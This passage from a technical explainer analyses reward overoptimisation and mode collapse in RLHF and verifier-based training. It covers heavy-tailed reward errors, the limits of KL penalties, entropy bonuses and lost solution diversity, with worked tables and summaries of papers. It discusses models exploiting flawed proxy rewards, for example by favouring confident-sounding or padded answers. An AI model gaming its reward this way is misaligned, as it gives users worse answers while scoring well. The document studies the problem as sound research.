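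| Method | KL at the peak | Proxy gain at the peak | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 27.2 | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 38.8 | 2.80 | 1.27 |

After these peaks, the gold reward fell. The two gains come from reward models with different scales, so the gap between them does not measure overstatement exactly. A KL of 27 is a large distance, since best-of-n would need nearly two trillion answers per prompt to reach it.

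### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a strong KL penalty limits the effect of reward errors depends on how often very large errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

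Otherwise it is light-tailed. The Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while the Pareto and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed.

Their Theorem 1 takes any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean. For any mean you name, however large, and any KL, however small, some other distribution reaches that mean within that KL. The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability above it to m/t, leaving the proportions on each side unchanged. Everything above the threshold is worth more than t, so the mean rises by at least about m. The KL is at most roughly

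$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{Q(>t)}$$

where Q(>t) is the original probability above t. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail the logarithm is proportional to t, and the KL does not vanish.

A Pareto distribution makes this concrete. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is t⁻² for t above 1. The mean reward is 2, the chance of exceeding 10,000 is one in 100 million, and rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. Moving 0.1% of the probability up there raises the mean by 0.001 × 20,000, or about 20. The KL is

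$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105$$

The same gain becomes even cheaper further out.

| Threshold | Probability moved above it | Rise in mean reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001% | 20 | 0.000002 |

With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, a KL of 0.0105 could raise the mean by at most 0.145.

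Raising β doesn't solve the problem when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every positive β. Z is then infinite, so no target distribution exists and the objective has no maximum. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model can reach an arbitrarily high score while 99.9% of its answers and its average true reward barely change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They find the same result when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold.

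Light tails give the opposite result. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then the average true reward under the target grows without limit as β falls to zero (Theorem 4). The printed theorem omits the assumption that the error and the true reward are independent, but the paper's discussion makes clear that this assumption is needed. With it, the result follows from the factoring argument above, because the error cannot change how the target weights true rewards.

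The theorem also requires lighter tails than the definition does. If the error's tail falls like e^(−x), Z is infinite at β = 1 and below, so no optimum exists there. With Gaussian tails, Z is finite for every positive β.

#### Tests on real reward models

No real reward is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 is especially far from heavy-tailed. The scores from a learned reward may still behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice.

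Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distributions of scores looked roughly Gaussian, except that the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.2377, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. They calculate that a model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and an average reward only 0.02571 higher.

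Two signs in the printed calculation are wrong. The KL formula contains −1339.70, but the printed result of 13.35 requires +1339.70. The reward formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019, and the printed 0.02571 is correct only if the chat model's average reward was −0.3329. Neither error affects the conclusion. A KL of 13.35 nats is enough to restrict a model to the best one in about 630,000 of its outputs, which would increase the reward by far more.

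These tests are reassuring about two reward models from several years ago. They concern the tail of the whole score, which gives only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, Theorem 4 seems to predict no decline, but Gao and colleagues found one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the theorem's independence assumption fails, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse.

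The true reward can stay bounded even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In one example, the true reward is Gaussian with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all other outputs. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre outputs, those with true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller favourable error to score highly. If we keep only outputs that score above a threshold, the average true reward is about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, falls to 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and then rises slowly towards 1. Unbiased, light-tailed errors can therefore produce a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured, although the best true reward theoretically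 attainable is unlimited.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. For a Gaussian true reward with variance v and a Gaussian error with variance w and covariance k, selecting scores above a high threshold s gives an average true reward of about

$$\frac{v + k}{v + w + 2k}\; s$$

When the true reward varies more than the error, this fraction is always positive, so the true reward keeps growing with more selection. This case is called benign because selection still helps, even though the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the selected outputs. If v + k is negative, selection lowers the true reward, but the proxy was already misleading before selection. In a fully Gaussian model, therefore, the true reward can't rise and then fall as selection increases.

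They also construct a case in which high errors coincide with low quality and the errors have a heavy tail. The true reward then falls to its minimum, whereas in Kwa and colleagues' theorem it only returns to its starting level. Oddly, the fall is faster when the tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier made the same distinction between useless and harmful overoptimisation, and tied it to the tail of the error. When errors depend on quality, the tail alone does not determine which of the two occurs.

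### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty can limit the average error in the reward. If errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ under the reference model, the average error of any trained model is at most σ√(2KL). Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the average size of the error is at most a multiple of the KL plus a constant. The constant depends on the average of an exponential of the error's size under the reference model, so it is infinite when the errors are heavy-tailed.

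The protection this gives depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target's KL is at most 1/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain. At β = 0.04 that limit is 25 nats, and with σ = 0.1 the average error is at most 0.71. At β = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats and the bound on the average error is 4.5, which is more than the whole range of the reward, so a penalty this weak guarantees nothing.

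*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides direct evidence that a KL penalty helps with an ordinary reward model, since training with the penalty did much better than training without it. With a reward model trained to score conservatively, the language model did better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty had been compensating for the ordinary reward model's errors, and that it made results worse once those errors were smaller.

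The KL penalty does not separate deserved reward from undeserved reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. The target distribution divides the whole sum by β, which scales both parts by the same factor.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer. Careful answers have a true reward of 0.8, confident-sounding ones 0.6 and useless ones 0. The proxy reward is 0.7 times the true reward, plus a bonus of 0.3 for sounding confident, so it gives 0.56 to careful answers, 0.72 to confident-sounding ones and 0 to useless ones.

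| β | Careful | Confident | Useless | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.320 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 34% | 0.424 | 0.454 |
| 0.15 | 25% | 73% | 1% | 0.671 | 0.643 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | under 0.01% | 0.714 | 0.608 |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 0.720 | 0.600 |

As β falls, the true reward peaks near β = 0.15 and then declines while the proxy keeps rising. A well-chosen β avoids the decline, but no β gets the true reward above about 0.643, although always giving careful answers would earn 0.8. At every β, training raises the odds of confident answers relative to careful ones. The KL penalty controls how far the model follows the proxy's wrong ranking, but changing the ranking requires a better reward, such as the conservative reward model above.

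Heavy tails weaken the case further, since the dangerous models in the Pareto example are only 0.01 nats from the reference. Other divergences are much more sensitive to such changes, although they don't correct the proxy's mistakes. The Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the trained model, is about 4.6 nats for all three rows of the Pareto table. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) that a Rényi penalty limits the average reward for a class of heavy tails where KL fails, though the class does not include Pareto tails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases a guarantee on the closely related chi-squared divergence.

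Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, and the evidence supports them. The penalty helps when reward errors are moderate and light-tailed and β is moderate, but many current recipes set β far below that range or omit the penalty.

### Goodhart's law and over-concentration compared

Overoptimisation concerns the average true reward, and over-concentration concerns how the probability is spread. Either can occur without the other.

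| | True reward does not fall | True reward falls |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-concentrated | A correct verifier removes wrong answers and keeps the odds among the right ones | A grader that overrates length leads a model to pad its answers in thousands of different ways |
| Over-concentrated | Tiny scoring errors at a low β select one joke from a million equally good ones | A model gives the same confident but inferior answer every time |

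A curve of gold reward against KL could not distinguish the two cases in the left column, because their average quality can be identical. An entropy measure could miss the difference between the two cases in the top row. To place a model in the table, a developer has to grade its answers and compare them with one another.

The placing also depends on the grouping of outputs: if the groups are "short" and "long", the padded answers are concentrated too.

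Goodhart's law and over-concentration are most closely related through β. A small β amplifies every reward difference, including those caused by errors in the reward, so lowering it can make both problems worse. If the reference model is uniform, the KL equals the drop in entropy, so the KL on the horizontal axis of an overoptimisation curve also measures concentration. In this case, best-of-60,000 sampling, at 10 nats, would cut the effective number of outputs by a factor of about 22,000.

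The link between Goodhart's law and over-concentration fails when the reference model is uneven. For example, a model that moves from a 90/10 split to 50/50 has a KL of 0.51 from the reference but a higher entropy than before. The link also fails in the Pareto example, where the proxy reward becomes almost meaningless while 99.9% of the distribution stays the same.

Over-concentration can also fairly be described as Goodhart's law at a higher level, because developers want a good distribution of answers and the average score per answer is only a proxy for that. This description fits the request for a random digit, where every digit is an acceptable answer and only the distribution is wrong. But it changes the meaning of "true reward". In all the measurements above, the true reward is a score for a single answer, and a more accurate reward model could in principle remove the gap between that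 score and the proxy.

Correcting the reward would not always restore variety. Even if the rewards in the earlier three-output example are perfectly accurate, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average true reward while nearly halving the effective number of outputs. A developer who planned to stop when the true reward peaked would see it only rise, and so would not detect the loss of variety.

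## Why a trained model can end up narrower than the optimum

With a correct verifier, the optimum multiplies the probability of every valid answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Real runs with verifiers still lose valid answers. One possible cause is model misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target distribution. Another is that such a setting exists but training never reaches it. Dymetman calls these the misspecification gap and the optimisation gap, and expects both in real runs.

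### Targets that a model cannot represent

An error-free verifier removes reward misspecification but not model misspecification, which is a limit of the model rather than the scores.

The filtered model is a demanding target for anything that writes one token at a time. Let s be the text so far, t a possible next token, and q(s) the chance that the reference model finishes with a valid answer if it continues from s. The filtered model then chooses t with probability

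$$f(t \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid s) \times \frac{q(s,t)}{q(s)}$$

Consider a reference model that opens a proof with "Suppose" half the time and with "First" half the time, and completes a valid proof after 10% of the "Suppose" openings and 2% of the "First" openings. The filtered model therefore opens with "Suppose" 83% of the time. To match it, a trained model has to estimate these success rates before writing the proof, and again at every later token. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and some simple verifiers, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model. Researchers suspect this is true even when the verifier only checks whether a particular word appears.

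Repeating a single valid answer is much easier because the model only has to learn one likely token at each position and doesn't have to estimate how other openings would turn out.

Dymetman's argument is that a small β makes the easy solution win. For two models π and π′ with valid shares μ and μ′, the difference in their distance from the target is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) = \big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \frac{\mu - \mu'}{\beta}$$

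The bracket compares how far the models are from the reference and doesn't depend on β. The last term compares their validity and grows without limit as β falls. If one model is even slightly more valid, it therefore scores higher on the objective when β is small enough, however far it has moved from the reference.

In an example with five outputs, three of them valid, one model is very close to the filtered model, at a total variation distance of 0.07, but 7% of its outputs are invalid. Another model puts 88% of its probability on one valid output and is at a distance of 0.54, but only 2% of its outputs are invalid. Their KLs from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second model scores higher on the regularised objective when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. At β = 0.001, it would score higher even if its advantage in validity were only a tenth of a percentage point.

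The identity is exact, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that, among the attainable models, those that produce invalid outputs least often are narrow. Dymetman infers this from how easily models memorise and how hard the filtered model is to match, and calls the result "a qualitative prediction grounded in these observations, not a formal guarantee". The argument would be much weaker if a large language model could closely approximate the filtered model while producing hardly any invalid outputs, which might be possible.

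### A model with 27 possible outputs

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a string of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible strings. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model is a trigram model, so the probability of the last token depends on both earlier tokens. Its distribution is only mildly uneven, and about 35% of its outputs are valid.

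The model being trained is a bigram model, which conditions only on the previous token. It predicts the last token without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. For each β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the exact objective, with no sampling.

| 1/β | β | Entropy | Most likely strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 strings |
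| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

Entropy fell from about 3.1 near the reference model to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. The effective number of strings was one for the trained model and about seven for the filtered model. Three strings held 97% of the probability at 1/β = 5, and a single string held 97% at 1/β = 10 (β = 0.1). The collapse was already severe at this β, which is far above the values in common use. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly drawn reference models and found the same pattern in each.

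Some bigram models are also closer to the filtered model than the one training produced. Dymetman computed the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model, and searched for the one with the lowest total variation distance from it. The table also includes a bigram model that generates only the three strings with a repeated token, in the same proportions as the reference model.

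| Bigram model | Valid outputs | Total variation distance | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forward KL | 39% | at least 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Lowest total variation distance found | at least 63% | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Three repeated-token strings | 100% | about 0.49 | infinite |
| Trained at a small β | over 99% | about 0.67 | about 6.3 |

The model with the lowest forward KL keeps all nine valid strings, but it also keeps many invalid ones. As a result, 61% of its outputs are wrong, which is hardly better than the reference model. Dymetman treats the top two rows as proof that the objective selects the wrong model, but rejecting this one is right, since a developer who wants correct answers would do the same.

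The model with three strings is a fairer comparison because it never fails the check. It is also as varied as a fully valid bigram model can be, because each of the three middle tokens can appear in only one string. If a middle token could follow two different first tokens, the last token would sometimes be wrong.

Model misspecification therefore explains why the model went from nine valid strings to three, but not why it went from three to one. Among fully valid models, the objective is highest for the one closest to the reference, and the best mixture of the three strings is always closer than any one of them alone. By Dymetman's figures, 000 has about a third of the filtered model's probability and the three repeated-token strings together have about half, so the best mixture would give 000 about 65%. The run at β = 0.2 ended almost exactly at that mixture. At β = 0.01, the mixture scores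 about 0.983 on the objective and the single string about 0.978, yet training ended on the single string.

### How training favours the answers it already samples

At β = 0, the objective has the same value for every mixture of correct answers, so it does not favour narrower output. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that at least one optimum puts all its probability on one correct answer, although they state that every optimum does. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence, which they derive from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

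The narrowing comes from the path that training takes across the flat region. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this path for a simple model with one adjustable score per output, trained on the exact gradient of the average reward. The odds between outputs i and j change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where a is the advantage, the output's reward minus the current average. If both outputs are correct and the verifier gives rewards of 0 and 1, both advantages equal 1 − μ, where μ is the share of correct outputs. The rate is then (p_i − p_j)(1 − μ). The more common answer pulls ahead of an equally good rival simply because it is more common, and its growing lead makes it pull ahead faster.

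Suppose a model initially gives two correct answers with probabilities 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer with probability 50%. Solving the equation gives the following path.

| Correct outputs | Leading answer's share of the correct outputs |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

Under the exact optimum with a KL penalty, the leading answer's share would stay at 60% throughout. This calculation includes no reward error or sampling noise, and the model can represent any distribution over the three answers. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which scales every advantage for a prompt by the same factor, so the model follows the same path at a different speed.

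The paper calls collapse inevitable and says that the odds favouring the more common answer grow exponentially. This overstates the speed when rewards are 0 and 1, because the training signal weakens as the model approaches full accuracy. In this example, each further tenfold cut in errors takes about ten times as much training, and the odds grow only with the square root of training time. A run that stops at 99% accuracy would still give the less common answer about one time in six. The derivation also covers only the average reward, whereas a KL penalty adds a term to the objective that pushes against collapse.

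Sampling makes the problem worse. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. An update can't reinforce an answer that wasn't sampled. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show that as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the gradient both approach zero, and they conclude that this makes collapse hard to reverse.

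### Why a small penalty does not undo the damage

With any positive β, the objective favours the reference odds, so a KL penalty should in principle pull the model back towards them. But Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the reward term in the gradient carries a factor of 1/β and dominates the other terms when β is small. The model therefore moves towards full accuracy almost as if there were no penalty. By the time the reward term fades, the correct answers may already have very unequal probabilities.

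Recovery from that point is extremely slow. For example, two correct answers may be equally likely under the reference model but have probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01% after training. In the simple model above, the penalty changes the logarithm of their odds at a rate proportional to β and to the product of the two probabilities. With β = 0.01 and the step size from the bigram experiment, 8,000 steps would reduce the log-odds only from 9.21 to about 9.20.

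Dymetman found this kind of failure with a full trigram model. The model can represent any distribution that gives each of the 27 strings some probability, so it has no misspecification gap. Exact gradient training from the reference model still collapsed at small β, because the run reached a region where the gradient was too small to bring it back to the target in the available steps. This was not a false optimum, since the objective for such a model has a single peak, at the target.

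Training first at a moderate β and then continuing at a smaller one substantially reduced the collapse, though Dymetman gives no figures. The odds formula suggests an explanation. A model that has reached the target at a moderate β already has the right odds among the valid strings, so training at a smaller β only has to remove the remaining invalid strings.

*ReToolSQL* reports a roughly similar result in language models. Lowering β in steps improved accuracy by 2.09% and left entropy at 0.20, twice the level of the run without a penalty but only half the starting value. On a larger, 31-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08. These per-token entropies don't measure how many different correct queries either model could still write.

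### Narrowing that spreads between prompts

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) studies how an update on one text changes the probabilities in another. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. When the feature vectors of two texts point in similar directions, an update on one text changes the scores for the other in a similar way.

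In two models with about three billion parameters each, Tomihari found that the feature vectors of unrelated texts had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). When no two vectors point in opposing directions, part of each update from a rewarded answer raises the log-probability of the sampled token in every other context, and raises it more than that of any other token. Rewarding a common phrase on one problem can therefore make that phrase more likely on others.

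This is only part of the update. The rest depends on how the feature vectors change, and its effect can differ between contexts. Answers with negative advantages also make their tokens less likely. The result shows how narrowing could spread, but not that a whole run must make outputs narrower overall.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. It measures variety by counting the different final answers a model gives to a question. After training, models gave fewer different answers than the base model did, even to questions they had not solved. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so the rewards for that question can't have caused the loss of variety. This loss is particularly harmful on unsolved questions because the model still needs to try different answers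 to find the right one.

### Training a model to answer 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and give its choice in a fixed format. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model for 500 steps at values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, with several random seeds.

Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually the answer 1, which the starting model already favoured. At every β, the optimum for this reward keeps both answers in the starting model's proportions.

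The result would be less striking if the starting model almost always chose 1, because the optimum would then look nearly the same as a collapsed model. GX-Chen and colleagues say only that 1 was more likely. But the starting proportions cannot explain why some runs ended on 2. The optimum never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more likely, so the path of training must have led those runs to 2.

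Many runs with a corrected reward learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often, so the model family was not the obstacle either. The most likely remaining causes are self-reinforcement and sampling noise. If 12 of the 16 answers in a group have the correct format, and eight of those are 1 and four are 2, the update contains twice as many positive examples of 1 as of 2. A chance majority early in training can determine which answer the model favours in the same way, which would explain why different seeds ended on different answers.

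The task is artificial and has single-digit answers, but it isolates the effect better than any mathematics benchmark because the two correct answers and their rewards are known exactly.

### Raising β in language models

The effect of a larger β should depend on the type of reward. With a learned reward model, a larger β makes the target distribution wider. With a correct verifier, it does not change the relative probabilities of correct answers in the target, so it can preserve variety among them only by changing the path of training.

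With a learned reward, a larger β does seem to make outputs more diverse. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did, though this compares only two values of β.

The best-known earlier study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023). According to Tomihari, it showed that RLHF helps models generalise to unfamiliar inputs but can substantially reduce the diversity of their outputs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites it for the claim that the KL term strongly influences the balance between diversity and alignment. That claim doesn't specify the direction of the influence, so it is not evidence that a larger β restores diversity.

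The results with verifiers are worse. *ARMOR*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the most direct study of KL strength and lost solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its accuracy on AIME24 was about to fall. They then continued training from that best checkpoint with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, using the checkpoint as the reference model.

| β | Accuracy on AIME24 as training continued |
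|---|---|
| 0 | Fell straight away |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Improved briefly or held, then fell |
| 1 | Stable, but stopped improving |

Huang and colleagues also measured both directions of the KL after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL from the trained model to the reference, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. A high forward KL means the trained model gives very low probability to some texts that the reference model would write. They take this as a sign that the model had dropped some earlier ways of solving problems. At β ≤ 0.1, raising the penalty did not restore what the model had lost, and at β = 1 it prevented the loss only by preventing further learning.

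Their evidence for lost solutions is indirect, because they did not sort the answers by method and count them. Dropping wrong answers or unusual wordings can also raise the forward KL. The reference model had already been through a long training run, so the measurements don't show what it had already lost.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is also doubtful. They attribute the narrowing to the reverse KL because it penalises dropped answers only lightly. But their main runs used GRPO's estimate of the penalty, whose gradient matches that of the forward KL. Runs with another estimate, whose gradient matches that of the reverse KL, showed the same accuracy trends. The direction of the KL may therefore matter less than they suggest.

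d'Aliberti and colleagues measured solutions more directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions, and its verifier identifies which one the model has found. When they varied β from 0.001 to 0.3, the effect depended on the task. A larger penalty preserved diversity on PantryPlan, a planning task with constraints. On MathIR, which consists of algebra problems, it gained little diversity and cost a great deal of accuracy. On graph colouring it left the model less diverse than their own remedy did, which keeps training on stored examples of each solution.

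A KL penalty also failed to prevent collapse in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the reward was the model's own certainty instead of a check on its code. With β = 0.005, the penalty slowed the collapse in runs on two models but didn't stop it. This is weak evidence about training with verifiers, because a reward for certainty directly encourages the model to concentrate its probability. The optimum is therefore narrow itself, and β = 0.005 is too small to widen it much.

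### What pass@k shows about narrowing

The usual evidence that training with verifiers narrows a model comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Dymetman cites Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt but sometimes worse over many. Tomihari summarises the same work as showing that training mainly changes how likely the model is to produce solutions the base model already had.

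A small loss of variety can have a large effect on these scores. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training moves nearly all the probability to one wrong answer and leaves 0.001% on the correct one, that chance falls to about 0.3%, while pass@1 drops by only one percentage point. Gains on easier problems can easily hide that drop in the average pass@1.

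The exact optimum cannot produce such a fall on training problems with a correct verifier, but on test problems anything that carries over between prompts could, in principle, cause one. The fall is therefore evidence of narrowing, though it doesn't show whether the model family or the training path is responsible.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that further training need not reduce pass@k, at least when correct answers from the reference model are added to each group. They continued training three models this way, each from its best checkpoint. Average pass@16 on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 62.3% for one model and from 70.6% to 72.2% for another, and stayed at 56.8% for the third. But the checkpoints had already been trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether they had lost anything relative to their base models. Sixteen attempts may also be too few to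 reveal the loss of rare solutions.

Pass@k can rise even as a model narrows, so d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For example, a model might answer a problem correctly 20% of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over four solutions. After training, it might be correct 90% of the time, with 95% of its correct answers using one solution and 5% using another. Pass@k has risen, but the chance that two correct answers use different solutions has fallen from 75% to 9.5%.

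| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 83% | over 99.99% |
| Expected number of different correct solutions in 8 attempts | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 75% | 9.5% |

Pass@8 improves, and the number of different solutions found barely changes because the trained model succeeds much more often, so only the last measure shows the collapse.

By that measure, the evidence for narrowing is strong. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each of five types of problem, using five random seeds. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training lowered the chance that two correct answers differed. The base model solved 73 of 128 Python test prompts in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

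They also tested seven commercial and open models without training them further. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted each problem in one set of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but it produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions on average, 512 attempts found between one and four. More attempts would recover little of the missing variety. These models have no matching checkpoints from before reinforcement learning, so the results show how narrow the models are but not how much of the narrowness came from that training.

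## Whether entropy bonuses prevent over-concentration

Raising β did little to keep correct answers varied in runs with verifiers. An entropy bonus is a more direct remedy. The developer adds αH(π) to the objective, where H(π) is the trained model's entropy and α is a weight. This term grows as the model spreads its probability more widely. Researchers who train robots and game-playing systems have used such bonuses for years. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls the role of these bonuses in language models "less clear" because teams have had strong results both with and without them.

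### What the bonus does to the optimum

With a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - (\alpha+\beta)\log \pi(y)\right]$$

Taking out a factor of −(α + β) leaves a reverse KL, as in the earlier derivation, and the maximiser is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

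The entropy bonus raises the effective temperature from β to α + β, which reduces the effect of every reward difference. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which brings them closer together. At β = 0 that power is zero, so the reference model has no effect. The bonus is then equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all possible texts, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats it this way.

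The higher temperature is useful. In the earlier three-output example at β = 0.01, A had 99.98% of the probability and B, which is nearly as good, had 0.02%. A bonus of α = 0.04 changes this to 85% and 15%. But the reference model's weaker influence is dangerous, because a language model can write far more nonsense than sense. Suppose the possible outputs also include a million nonsense strings, each with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 0. The reference model would produce one of them once in a million attempts.

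At β = 0.01 and α = 0.09, each nonsense string has a weight of (10⁻¹²)^0.1, or 0.063, and their combined weight is 63,096. The weight of A is 0.1^0.1 × e^10, or 17,496, and that of B is 7,481. The nonsense strings therefore get 72% of the probability.

| β | α | A | B | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 85% | 15% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 76% | 23% | 1.3% |
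| 0.01 | 0.09 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 38% | 62% | almost 0 |

The effective temperature is 0.1 in both the fourth row and the last, so rewards count equally in both, and the difference in nonsense comes only from the weaker reference model. The useful range of α can also be narrow. In the table, raising α from 0.06 to 0.14 increases the share of nonsense from about 1% to 99%.

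Like the KL penalty, the entropy bonus does not correct the reward's ranking errors. In the earlier example with careful, confident-sounding and useless answers, the average true reward was 0.608 at β = 0.05. Adding a bonus with α = 0.1 raises it to 0.646, about the same as raising β to 0.15. But confident-sounding answers are still 2.9 times as likely as careful ones, and no value of α can reverse that order.

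The raters' taste for familiar text is an exception. If the reward contains an undeserved term of a × log π_ref, the optimum raises the reference odds to the power (a + β)/(α + β), so an entropy bonus with α = a cancels the bias exactly. For the random digit with a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this bonus would return the probability of 7 from 99.98% to the reference model's 40%. However, it would also raise the effective temperature to 0.6, so a reward advantage of 1 would make an output only about five times as likely as the alternative.

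### Why full support is a weak guarantee

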